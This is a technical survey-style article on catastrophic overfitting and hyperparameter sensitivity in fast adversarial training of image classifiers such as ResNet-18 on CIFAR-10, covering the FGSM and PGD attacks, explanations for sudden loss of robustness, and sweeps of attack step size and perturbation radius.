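# Hyperparameter sensitivity and few-seed reporting in adversarial training

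## Adversarial training, catastrophic overfitting and random seeds

Adversarial training teaches neural networks to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered very slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network misclassifies them. During training, an attack algorithm alters each image to raise the network's error, and the network learns from the altered image instead of the original. Strong attacks make training slow because they need many passes through the network per image. Attacks that need fewer passes make it faster, but training with them sometimes ends in catastrophic overfitting, an abrupt loss of nearly all the network's robustness. Whether this happens can depend on small changes to the settings and on the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices.

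Most of the evidence comes from small images and a small network, because adversarial training takes a lot of computing time. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, CIFAR-100 has the same number in a hundred classes, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes at 64 by 64. The usual network is ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, or a close variant. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reran about twenty training methods under one protocol, and a single run with a strong attack took just under two hours on CIFAR-10 and nearly eight on Tiny-ImageNet. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, also trained on full-size ImageNet, but considered it too large for a comprehensive search over settings.

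### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The perturbation $\delta$ is added to the image, and the constraint limits the change in each pixel to at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation radius. On CIFAR-10 the usual radius is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. In the inner problem (the max), the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that makes this network's loss on this image as high as possible. In the outer problem (the min), the trainer looks for weights that make the average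 loss under these worst-case perturbations as low as possible.

If the inner problem could be solved exactly, a small loss would guarantee that no allowed perturbation could produce a larger one, but in practice nobody can solve it exactly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, point out that computing the optimal perturbation is NP-hard, and that the maximum is inside the average, so every image needs its own search. The search must be repeated each time the image comes round, because the weights have changed. All adversarial training is therefore approximate, and the methods differ largely in how thoroughly they search.

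For several test images, Mądry and colleagues started a multi-step search from 100,000 random points inside the allowed region, and the losses it reached clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as a sign that several gradient steps find a perturbation about as damaging as any gradient-based method will find, though they granted that isolated worse ones might exist. The experiment does not show that the same is true of a one-step search.

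### Three attacks and what they cost

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is that one-step search:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. FGSM moves every pixel the full distance $\varepsilon$ in that direction, regardless of the gradient's magnitude. This would solve the inner problem exactly if the loss were linear across the allowed region, but the solution gets worse as the loss curves more.

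FGSM-RS adds a random start. It first draws a perturbation $\eta$ uniformly from the allowed region and takes the gradient there:

$$\delta = \Pi\big[\eta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y))\big]$$

The operator $\Pi$ clips every entry back into the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. The attack step size $\alpha$ is how far the step moves each pixel. It is separate from the learning rate, which controls how far training moves the weights. Wong and colleagues recommended $\alpha = 1.25\,\varepsilon$, which is 10/255 at the usual radius.

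Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step $N$ times, with a fresh gradient each time:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi\big[\delta^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta^{t}, y))\big]$$

PGD-10 takes ten steps, typically of about 2/255, so it can change direction when the loss surface bends.

Ordinary training computes one gradient per batch of images, to update the weights. FGSM and FGSM-RS add one more for the attack, so an epoch (one pass through the training images) takes about twice as much computation as in ordinary training. PGD adds $N$, so PGD-10 computes eleven gradients per batch. Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 runs took 33 minutes with FGSM and 116 with PGD.

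Attacks are also used to test the network after training, when strength matters more than speed. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a named attack, so it depends on which attack is used. A common choice is PGD-50-10, which takes fifty steps from each of ten random starts and keeps the worst result. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into AutoAttack: two versions of PGD that need no tuning, a third gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses up to 5,000 queries to the network instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. The settings are the same for every network, so nobody can weaken the test by tuning it badly.

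Stronger attacks guard against gradient masking, where a network looks robust only because its gradients mislead weak attacks. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reports two clear cases. After catastrophic overfitting, both networks still scored about 25% under fifty-step PGD but less than 8% under AutoAttack.

### A collapse seen from outside

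Pan also reran plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 at the usual radius. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, stayed high, and accuracy on unaltered images rose. The collapse was not visible in the training loss. When Pan repeated the training with closer monitoring, runs with three seeds all collapsed between epochs 19 and 21.

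An earlier run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion went much the same way. Around epoch 23 of 30, test accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Up to that point the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the cheap attack had been doing nearly as well as the expensive one. The jump in FGSM accuracy is an oddity in itself: Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, note that it can end up above accuracy on clean images, as if the attack were helping. They add that most single-step methods cannot recover once this has happened. (Why the fall is so abrupt is a question for the next section.)

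Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Their comparison of starting points also shows that accuracy on clean images reveals little about robustness. With the same step size, FGSM training from a zero start reached 85.18% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under PGD-50-10, while training from a random start reached 85.32% and 44.01%. Each figure is an average over three seeds.

Anyone who wants to count collapses needs a rule, and Pan supplies one that works on the per-epoch validation curves of any old training log. A run has collapsed if

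- accuracy under PGD-10 drops by more than 30 points in one epoch,
- it then stays below 10% for the next three epochs, and
- accuracy under FGSM remains above 30%.

The last condition separates catastrophic overfitting from a run that fails on everything. Here, a run that meets the rule is collapsed, and any other run is healthy. A configuration's collapse rate is the probability, over random seeds, that a run of it collapses.

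The thresholds suit CIFAR-10. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, no method gets above 33% under PGD-10 on CIFAR-100, so a 30-point fall is barely possible there. On Tiny-ImageNet no method gets above 27%, which practically rules one out. Pan still counts at least nine collapses among the benchmark's CIFAR-100 runs, presumably by a looser reading of the rule. The rule would also miss a collapse that came too late in training to leave three more epochs to check. It also depends on the validation images. One of Pan's failed runs held 59% under PGD-10 on those images until the end of training, while its test accuracy under fifty-step PGD fell to 25.6%.

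### Robust overfitting is something else

Catastrophic overfitting is easily confused with robust overfitting, a different problem that Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) described and named in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They trained networks with PGD-10 for much longer than usual. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Robust overfitting appeared on every dataset they tried, with both single-step and multi-step attacks.

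Catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting differ in speed and size, but it is more useful to distinguish them by the images on which they appear. After catastrophic overfitting, the network fails against a stronger attack even on its own training images, so Wong and colleagues could detect it with five steps of PGD on a single training batch. That check does not reveal robust overfitting, in which the network keeps improving on the training images under the same attack as before and gets worse only on images it has not seen. A run can avoid catastrophic overfitting and still show robust overfitting. In Rice and colleagues' FGSM-RS training without a collapse, robust accuracy fell from 46.3% at its best to 40.2% at the end.

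### Settings

Eight settings come up repeatedly in the evidence. The right-hand column gives their values in Pan and Yao's benchmark for reference.

| Setting | What it controls | Benchmark value |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ | Largest change allowed to any pixel | 8/255 |
| Attack step size $\alpha$ | How far one attack step moves each pixel | Depends on the method |
| Learning-rate schedule | How large the weight updates are, and how that changes over training | One rise and fall (OneCycle), rate 0.1 |
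| Number of epochs | Length of training | 100 |
| Weight decay | Constant pull of the weights towards zero | 0.0005 |
| Regularisation weight | Factor that multiplies an added penalty in the loss | Depends on the method |
| Weight averaging (EMA) | Running average of the weights, often used as the final model | Decay 0.9995 per update |
| Checkpoint selection | Which saved model counts as the result | Best PGD-10 accuracy on validation images |

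Practice varies widely around these values. Wong and colleagues used a cyclic schedule, which raises the learning rate linearly from zero and then lowers it, and reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in only 15 epochs. Rice and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. The regularisation weight exists only in methods that add a penalty, such as one on gradients that change direction inside the allowed region, and each penalty has its own scale. In the benchmark's protocol, the settings in the last two rows of the table affect which weights are evaluated, not the training itself, so a respectable score can come from a model saved before its run collapsed.

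### What a seed controls, and how papers average over seeds

A training run uses random numbers to set the initial weights, shuffle the images, crop and flip them (data augmentation), and, for attacks with a random start, pick a new starting point for every image in every epoch. The seed determines all of these numbers. Two of Pan's runs shared a seed and differed only in a rule that first had an effect at epoch 19, and they were bitwise identical until then.

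The same seed can still behave differently from one experiment to another. Pan found that adding measurements in the middle of training changed which seeds collapsed, because the measurements used the same stream of random numbers as training and so changed all the later draws. The same should apply to any change of method that uses more or fewer random draws, so running both methods with seed 1 does not produce a matched pair.

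Papers usually report the result for each configuration as a mean ± a measure of spread or uncertainty over a few seeds, often three to five. The value after the ± may be the standard deviation, which measures how far single runs scatter around the mean, or the standard error, which measures how uncertain the mean is. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. With three seeds it is 58% of the standard deviation, so readers need to know which of the two a paper reports.

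Wong and colleagues show standard errors over three seeds in their plot of robust accuracy against step size, but standard deviations over ten seeds in a table of FGSM variants on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their own method scores 86.21 ± 0.75% in that table, and an older variant scores 34.58 ± 36.06%. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so with a spread that wide, runs must have landed far from the mean on both sides, and 34.58% poorly describes the result of any one run. Sometimes the ± measures variation within training instead of across seeds. Rice and colleagues report a final robust error of 51.4 ± 0.41% for their CIFAR-10 model, where 0.41 is the spread over the last five epochs.

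## Theory and instrumented runs: why robustness collapses abruptly

A healthy FGSM run on CIFAR-10 maintains a robust accuracy of around 45%, while a collapsed one ends near zero. Small changes in settings usually produce small changes in results, so an explanation has to account for the size of this gap as well as its cause. Researchers have studied the problem through proofs about simplified networks and through instrumented runs, which take many extra measurements during training. The best-supported part of the explanation concerns how well a single gradient describes the loss around an image.

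### When one gradient is enough

FGSM relies on a linear approximation of the loss:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \delta^\top \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

Each pixel contributes separately to the last term, so the FGSM step maximizes it. The step is guaranteed to be the worst perturbation for the real loss only if the sign of each gradient entry stays constant across the allowed region. If the signs change, FGSM can push pixels in the wrong direction.

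Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close a network comes to this condition. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the expected cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big]$$

The offset $\eta$ is uniformly distributed over the allowed region. Alignment is 1 when the loss is linear in that region. When alignment is near 0, the gradient at the image gives almost no information about the gradient a short distance away.

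In their run that collapsed at about epoch 23, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the same epoch that PGD accuracy dropped to zero. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations also fell, so the two attacks no longer pointed in similar directions. One measurement per epoch is too coarse to show which of these changes came first. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same failure with a different single-step attack, so it is not specific to FGSM.

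A ResNet-18 with random initial weights has an alignment of 0.85. For a network with a single convolutional layer, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that random weights give an alignment of at least 0.5 at any radius, in the limit of many filters and image patches, and close to 1 when the radius is small compared with the pixel values. Poor alignment therefore has to develop during training.

### A collapse in a network with four filters

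To see how it develops, they trained a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters, using FGSM at a radius of 10/255. A filter is a small grid of weights that responds to one pattern wherever it occurs in the image. This network collapsed between epochs 5 and 6, and its PGD accuracy and alignment dropped simultaneously, as they had in ResNet-18. One of the four filters had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector known for amplifying fine noise, and had grown far larger than the other three. Setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse.

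The network is small enough that the cause can be traced. Each filter response passes through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, so only positive responses contribute to the input gradient. On an unaltered image, most of the Laplace filter's responses were negative and contributed nothing. A little random noise made nearly half of them positive. The gradients at the image and at its noisy copy therefore came from largely different parts of the network, and their cosine was close to zero.

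A collapse can therefore occur without depth or a huge number of weights. It is less clear how far the example applies to deep networks, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in them.

### The feedback loop

The shape of the loss determines how good the attack is, and the attack supplies the images on which the network trains. Together these two dependencies form a loop:

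1. The loss surface bends around some training images, and FGSM finds perturbations that fall short of the worst ones.
2. The weight update lowers the loss on these weaker perturbations. The worse ones nearby do not enter the training loss.
3. More bending now costs nothing in training loss, and it can even lower the loss by weakening FGSM further.
4. Eventually the attacked images are no harder than clean ones. The network fits both, while PGD succeeds on nearly every image.

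This would explain the all-or-nothing outcome. While the loss surface is only slightly curved, FGSM still finds perturbations harmful enough for training to correct the weakness. Past some point, each update makes the next attack less effective. A slightly larger attack step or a different order of images may barely affect a run that stays short of that point, but a run pushed past it can lose all its robustness.

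Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, provide the most direct evidence for the loop. They tracked the curvature of the loss, defined as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input, averaged over 100 training images. On CIFAR-10 at the usual radius, curvature rose at almost the same rate under FGSM and PGD training during the first epochs. It then levelled off under PGD but rose sharply under FGSM at the moment of collapse. In a companion experiment on altered images, it ended 100 times higher under FGSM than under PGD. PGD limits the curvature because it can still find the perturbations that FGSM misses once the surface is curved.

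An older explanation did not survive testing. FGSM always moves each pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, so its perturbations lie at the corners of the allowed region, and Wong and colleagues had suggested that a random start helps by adding variety. Andriushchenko and Flammarion forced PGD's perturbations onto the corners too. Over five seeds, robust accuracy was 50.64 ± 0.23%, against 50.48 ± 0.20% for ordinary PGD, while FGSM ended at zero. Corners are harmless if the attack picks the right one. (Their own account of the random start, that it shortens the perturbation on average, belongs with the evidence on step sizes.)

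### The same event at a finer time scale

In a single-author preprint, Pan examined training within the epoch in which the collapse happens. While training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM, Pan saved the current weights and their exponential moving average (EMA) every 100 batches. The collapse occurred between two consecutive checkpoints of the current weights.

| Measurement on the current weights | Last healthy checkpoint | 100 batches later |
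|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack and PGD-10 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The averaged weights kept 44–46% robust accuracy under PGD-10 throughout. Measured with checkpoints every 25 batches, the fall took about 75 batches. A weak multi-step attack would not have revealed the fall, because robust accuracy under a three-step attack with step size 2/255 rose to 86% while PGD-10 was breaking the network.

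Pan then asked whether training could have noticed the move from the averaged weights $\bar w$ to the current weights $w$. The test evaluates the network at points on the straight line between them,

$$w(\lambda) = \bar w + \lambda\,(w - \bar w), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1,$$

and recomputes the attack at each point. Pan did this for twelve pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it. The training loss stayed within ±7.5% of its level along every line, and the collapsed end was no better than the averaged end. On the six lines from after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy lost 69–77% of its value, with a sharp bend 60 to 80% of the way along.

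If the training loss is flat in some direction, its gradient in that direction is almost zero, and so is the expected weight update. Noise from random batches can then move the weights freely, and training does not restore the lost robustness, which completes the feedback loop. Pan describes the collapse as a sideways drift off a plateau.

The word "flat" needs some care, though. Pan's protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads part of the target probability over the wrong classes. With ten classes, this keeps the loss above roughly 1.5 even for a perfect fit, while a network that gives every class equal probability has a loss of 2.3. A band of ±7.5% covers about a third of the range between these values. The finding that the collapsed weights have no lower training loss is the stronger of the two results because it does not depend on the width of the band. The line is also not the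 path that training took between its endpoints.

Random drift does not fully explain the collapse either. Pan's three seeds all collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 of 100, and random drift alone would probably have produced more scattered times. Pan also grants that plain FGSM training has a persistent bias, which eventually shifts the averaged weights too. The rival explanations are mostly about what pushes the network towards collapse.

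### Features of the data

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether features of the images can trigger the collapse. They gave each CIFAR-10 class its own faint pattern and added it to every image of that class, changing each pixel by a fixed amount $\beta$. They then trained with FGSM at radii $\varepsilon$ of 4/255 and 6/255, where training on the original images does not collapse. With the patterns added, training collapsed when $\beta$ was about equal to $\varepsilon$. When $\beta$ was much smaller, the patterns made no difference, and when it was much larger, the network could classify robustly from the patterns alone.

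Their explanation is that a pattern of this strength is easy to learn and identifies the class perfectly on clean images, but an attacker can largely erase it. A robust network has to combine it with features of the photograph that are harder to learn, and this makes the network more non-linear, which breaks FGSM. Once FGSM fails, the network can drop the harder features. With $\beta$ at 8/255 and $\varepsilon$ at 6/255, the network used both the photographs and the patterns until about epoch 8. After the collapse, its accuracy on the original photographs fell and it relied on the patterns alone.

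A control experiment supports this reading. The researchers removed from each photograph every component that overlapped with the patterns, leaving the network nothing to combine. Curvature stayed low, and none of the combinations of $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ led to a collapse. This is the best causal evidence for any of the rival accounts, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the collapse appeared or disappeared with it.

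The evidence that this explanation carries over from planted patterns to natural images is weaker. Removing the high frequencies (fine detail) from CIFAR-10 prevented the collapse at 8/255, raising the robust accuracy of FGSM training from 0.0% to 47.0%. At 16/255, accuracy stayed at 0.0% with the same filter. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conjecture that the features responsible may change with the radius, but they have no way to list those features for a real dataset, a task they consider equivalent to solving adversarial robustness itself.

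### Shortcuts, large weights and backdoors

In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for what produces the collapsed network's high FGSM accuracy. They trained with FGSM-RS at 16/255 and found that the early layers became distorted first and most severely. The largest singular values of those layers' filters (a measure of how strongly a filter can amplify its input) nearly tripled. Removing the largest 10% of the weights in the first five layers cut FGSM accuracy by 22 points, while removing small weights changed almost nothing. The researchers conclude that these large weights form "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which defend only against the single-step attack.

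The removal also raised PGD accuracy, but only to 2.65%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. So the large weights do seem to support the false robustness, but removing them revealed little real robustness. Pan compared weights before and after a collapse and found the largest changes elsewhere, in the later layers. Restoring the one-fifth of weight tensors that had changed most raised PGD-10 accuracy from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% originally. The two results may be compatible, since the later layers of a ResNet-18 hold most of its weights and a small change in an early layer can have large effects on later ones. Neither result supports the idea that a deep network has a single faulty part, like the Laplace filter, that could be removed.

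*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a small pattern, or trigger, in the training images and the network learns to base its answer on it. In fast adversarial training, the training attack would supply the trigger by accident. It computes each perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation can carry information about that label, and a network that uses this information classifies attacked images easily. That would explain why accuracy on FGSM-attacked images can exceed accuracy on clean images.

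To test this, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty that discouraged perturbations of the same class from resembling one another. At 16/255, ordinary FGSM-RS training ended with 0.00% accuracy under PGD-10, and training with the penalty ended with 33.99%. However, in collapsed networks, the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely, which is odd if each one marks its class. Zhao and colleagues answer that the trigger is only a small part of the perturbation.

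They also took collapsed FGSM-RS networks, trained all the weights for one epoch on clean images and then resumed adversarial training. All three runs were stable and finished at about 34% under PGD-10, though Zhao and colleagues warn that collapse tends to return after such repairs. The result suggests that the perturbations were still helping to keep the network collapsed, unless the repair settings made the difference. Pan's view is that the training attack has no effect after a collapse, so the network is in practice already training on clean images. If that were entirely true, an extra epoch of clean images should have changed little.

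### Shared features and the mixed Hessian

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, mainly study robust overfitting. They distinguish features that belong to one class from features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. They compute a score by measuring how much each feature contributes to the network's output for each class, comparing these profiles between classes and adding up the positive similarities. In multi-step training at 8/255, the score fell from 25.6 at the best checkpoint to 9.0 at the last. In a single-step run, it was 2.1 after the collapse.

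They fairly describe the collapse as compatible with their theory. The experiment has only three checkpoints, at epoch 10, at the best point and after the collapse, so it cannot show whether the loss of shared features came before the loss of robustness or followed from it. The theory also implies that softened labels should preserve shared features. Pan's FGSM runs used strongly softened labels and still collapsed, so either this protection is too weak in single-step training or the loss of shared features is a symptom of the collapse.

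*A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting* (ICML 2026) attributes the collapse to rapid growth of the mixed Hessian. This term normally refers to the second derivatives of the loss taken once with respect to the weights and once with respect to the input. They measure how much a weight update changes the input gradient. If they become very large, even a small update can substantially change the gradients around each image. This would fit a collapse that takes only 75 batches, and it predicts that the mixed Hessian will surge measurably before robustness falls. The paper also reports that a penalty designed to limit this growth prevents the collapse.

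Preventing collapse with a penalty is weak evidence for the theory behind that penalty. Penalties on misaligned gradients (the GradAlign method), unusually large weights and class-specific perturbations have all prevented collapses, but each came with a different explanation. They may all interrupt the same loop at different points.

### Can anyone tell which run will collapse?

Each account predicts conditions under which a collapse becomes more likely, but none has forecast whether a particular seed will collapse. The planted-pattern experiments come closest to predicting which settings cause collapse, with the rule that it starts when $\beta$ is about equal to $\varepsilon$. However, the researchers chose $\beta$ themselves in those experiments, and nobody can directly measure a corresponding value for ordinary photographs.

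Some properties of the images help show where a collapse begins. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) divided CIFAR-10's training images into subsets by the size of their input gradients and trained a separate network with FGSM-RS on each subset. As the attack step size increased, the subsets with large gradients collapsed first. Pan found a related order among validation images. About 16% of the initially robust images lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image did. These images already had smaller margins between the correct class and its nearest rival while the network was still robust. A second training run reproduced the order moderately well (a rank correlation of 0.48). However, monitoring the low-margin images separately did not give an earlier warning.

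Measurements taken once per epoch give little warning of collapse. Pan tested two standard early-warning statistics, rising variance and rising correlation between successive values, on the training curves from the FastAT benchmark. These statistics signalled only 3 of 11 collapses. A widening gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is no more reliable, because gaps of 15 points also occur in healthy runs.

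Measurements every 50 batches do reveal a signal. The cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200–300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy fell. This happened with all three seeds. In the two seeds that Pan analysed further, the variance of the cosine rose by a factor of 150 to 280 over the last 3,000 batches before accuracy fell, which might allow a much earlier warning. But all of these runs collapsed, so we can't tell from them how often the same signals would appear in a run that doesn't.

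The cosine can also look healthy in a run that fails. It was 0.854 in the failed run that looked robust on Pan's validation images until the end of training. Extra measurements can change which seeds collapse, so a forecast from an instrumented run doesn't apply to the ordinary run with the same seed. Giving the measurements their own random-number generator should fix this problem.

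## Sweeps of the attack step size and perturbation radius

The feedback loop behind a collapse starts when a single attack step lands in the wrong place, so the length of that step should affect the risk of collapse. Researchers test this by training the same network many times, changing one hyperparameter between runs and comparing the final robust accuracy. Most of these sweeps vary either the attack step size $\alpha$ or the perturbation radius $\varepsilon$.

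### The step size at a radius of 8/255

Wong and colleagues ran the first clear sweep. They trained with FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, kept the radius at 8/255 and varied the step size from 1/255 to 16/255, with three seeds per point. Robust accuracy rose with the step size up to 10/255. A slightly larger step did not improve it further, and every step above 11/255 ended at 0% robust accuracy.

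| Attack step size | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| 16/255, with early stopping | 70.93% | 40.38% |

Robust accuracy rises by two points to its peak of 46% as the setting increases from 8/255 to 10/255, then falls to zero at 12/255, two brightness levels higher.

The best step size lies just below the one at which training collapses because, as long as the loss stays nearly linear, a longer step makes a stronger attack and the network learns from harder images. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* shows this on a robust network, where the loss under FGSM-RS came closer to the loss under PGD-10 as the step grew. Tuning the step for robust accuracy therefore moves it closer to the size at which training collapses.

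Early stopping partly makes up for a badly chosen step size. Wong and colleagues used their one-batch PGD check to stop training as soon as it detected a collapse. With a step size of 16/255, this gave 40.38% robust accuracy, about six points below the best setting. Clean accuracy was 13 points lower, because training ended before the network had finished learning.

The collapse at large step sizes is reliable enough that other researchers have induced it deliberately. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* raised the step size to 14/255 to observe the collapse of a ResNet-18.

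### The largest radius that works

Wong and colleagues recommended $\alpha = 1.25\,\varepsilon$. Andriushchenko and Flammarion kept that ratio and varied the radius from 1/255 to 16/255, again on CIFAR-10 with 30 epochs, but with five seeds per point. Plain FGSM worked up to 6/255. FGSM-RS worked up to 9/255 and scored 0% at 10/255. The random start raised the limit by 3/255, which was enough to prevent failure at the usual radius but not at larger ones.

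Early stopping helps less at a large radius. At 16/255 it gave FGSM-RS 22.24%, while PGD-10 training reached 30.65%.

A second attack step also raises the radius at which training starts to fail, but does not prevent failure entirely. PGD-2, with two steps of half the radius each, reached 48.43 ± 0.40% at 8/255, close to PGD-10. At 16/255 it averaged 9.92 ± 14.00%, which is roughly what two runs near 25% and three at zero would give.

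The limit also depends on the data. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, FGSM-RS already scored 0.00% at 8/255 in all five runs. On ImageNet, with the larger ResNet-50 network, even plain FGSM did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, FGSM-RS collapsed around the third epoch and finished at 0.1%, while plain FGSM kept 20.6%, the reverse of their order on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs over several seeds, so this result may have been bad luck, but it is a reason not to assume that a random start always helps.

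### Variety or length?

Wong and colleagues argued that a random start helps because the network also trains on pixel changes smaller than $\varepsilon$, which makes the perturbations more varied. Two of their observations fit this explanation. First, training collapses with a step of $2\varepsilon$, which pushes every pixel to the edge of the allowed region wherever it started. Second, when they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, more of the pixel changes were smaller than $\varepsilon$ than when they attacked a network that had not collapsed.

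Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that the random start works by making perturbations shorter. They had already shown that PGD trains perfectly well when forced to the corners of the allowed region, which is hard to square with a need for variety. Their own account rests on the second-order expansion of the loss:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta^\top \nabla_x L(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top \nabla_x^2 L(x)\,\delta$$

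FGSM ignores the last term, which grows with the square of the perturbation's length, so shortening the perturbation reduces the possible error. ReLU networks have kinks where second derivatives don't exist, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested the claim empirically. They took perturbations that changed every pixel by $\varepsilon$ and reset some of the changes to zero, which shortens the perturbation without reducing its largest single change. Over 512 test images, the error of the linear approximation depended strongly on the perturbation's length.

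How much shorter does a random start make the perturbation? Take one pixel value whose gradient is positive. It starts at $\eta$, drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, moves up by $\alpha$, and stops at $\varepsilon$ if it would go further. The average of its squared displacement is

$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\left[\int_{\alpha-\varepsilon}^{\varepsilon} x^2\,dx + \alpha\,\varepsilon^2\right] = -\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}$$

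The integral covers starting points from which the pixel stays inside the region, and $\alpha\,\varepsilon^2$ covers those from which it hits the edge. A negative gradient gives the same answer by symmetry. An image has $d$ such values (3,072 on CIFAR-10), and the mean length cannot exceed the root of the mean squared length, so for any step up to $2\varepsilon$

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

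With thousands of pixel values, the bound is close to exact. For $\alpha = 1.25\,\varepsilon$, the three terms are $-0.326$, $0.781$ and $0.333$ times $\varepsilon^2$. Their sum is $0.789\,\varepsilon^2$, and its square root is $0.888\,\varepsilon$. At a radius of 8/255, that is about 7.1/255 per pixel, compared with 8/255 for plain FGSM. At $\alpha = 2\varepsilon$, the formula gives exactly $\varepsilon$, so the perturbation is no shorter than plain FGSM's. The collapse at 16/255 is therefore equally consistent with this explanation and the one about variety.

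### A plain step of 7/255

The length account makes a prediction that the variety account does not. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness at all should do about as well as FGSM-RS, because its perturbations are about as long. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this at a radius of 8/255 with five seeds, using early stopping throughout:

| Training attack | Accuracy under PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|
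| FGSM, step 8/255 | 36.35 ± 1.74% |
| FGSM, step 7/255 | 45.35 ± 0.48% |
| FGSM-RS, step 10/255 | 45.60 ± 0.19% |

Shortening the step by one brightness level recovered nine points, and the remaining quarter of a point is within the noise of five seeds. In the PGD-2 experiments, adding a random start lowered accuracy from 48.43% to 45.06%, and doubling the step raised it back to 48.07%. This is also what one would expect if the main effect of the random start were to shorten the perturbation.

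Early stopping limits what the test can prove, though, because the test compares the best point each run reached, and a run that would have collapsed later still scores well. A plain step of 7/255 from the unaltered image never leaves the smaller region of radius 7/255, so this is equivalent to FGSM training at that radius. Without early stopping, plain FGSM worked only up to 6/255, while FGSM-RS at 8/255 averaged 45.10 ± 0.56% at the end of training. The two attacks reach the same accuracy but probably have different collapse rates.

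As a check across both sweeps, the next table lists the lengths the formula gives for settings with a known outcome. The result for the 12/255 step comes from Wong and colleagues, who used a somewhat lower learning rate, and the others come from Andriushchenko and Flammarion.

| Training attack | Radius | Step | Length per pixel | Without early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6/255 | 6/255 | 6.0/255 | Healthy |
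| FGSM-RS | 8/255 | 10/255 | 7.1/255 | Healthy |
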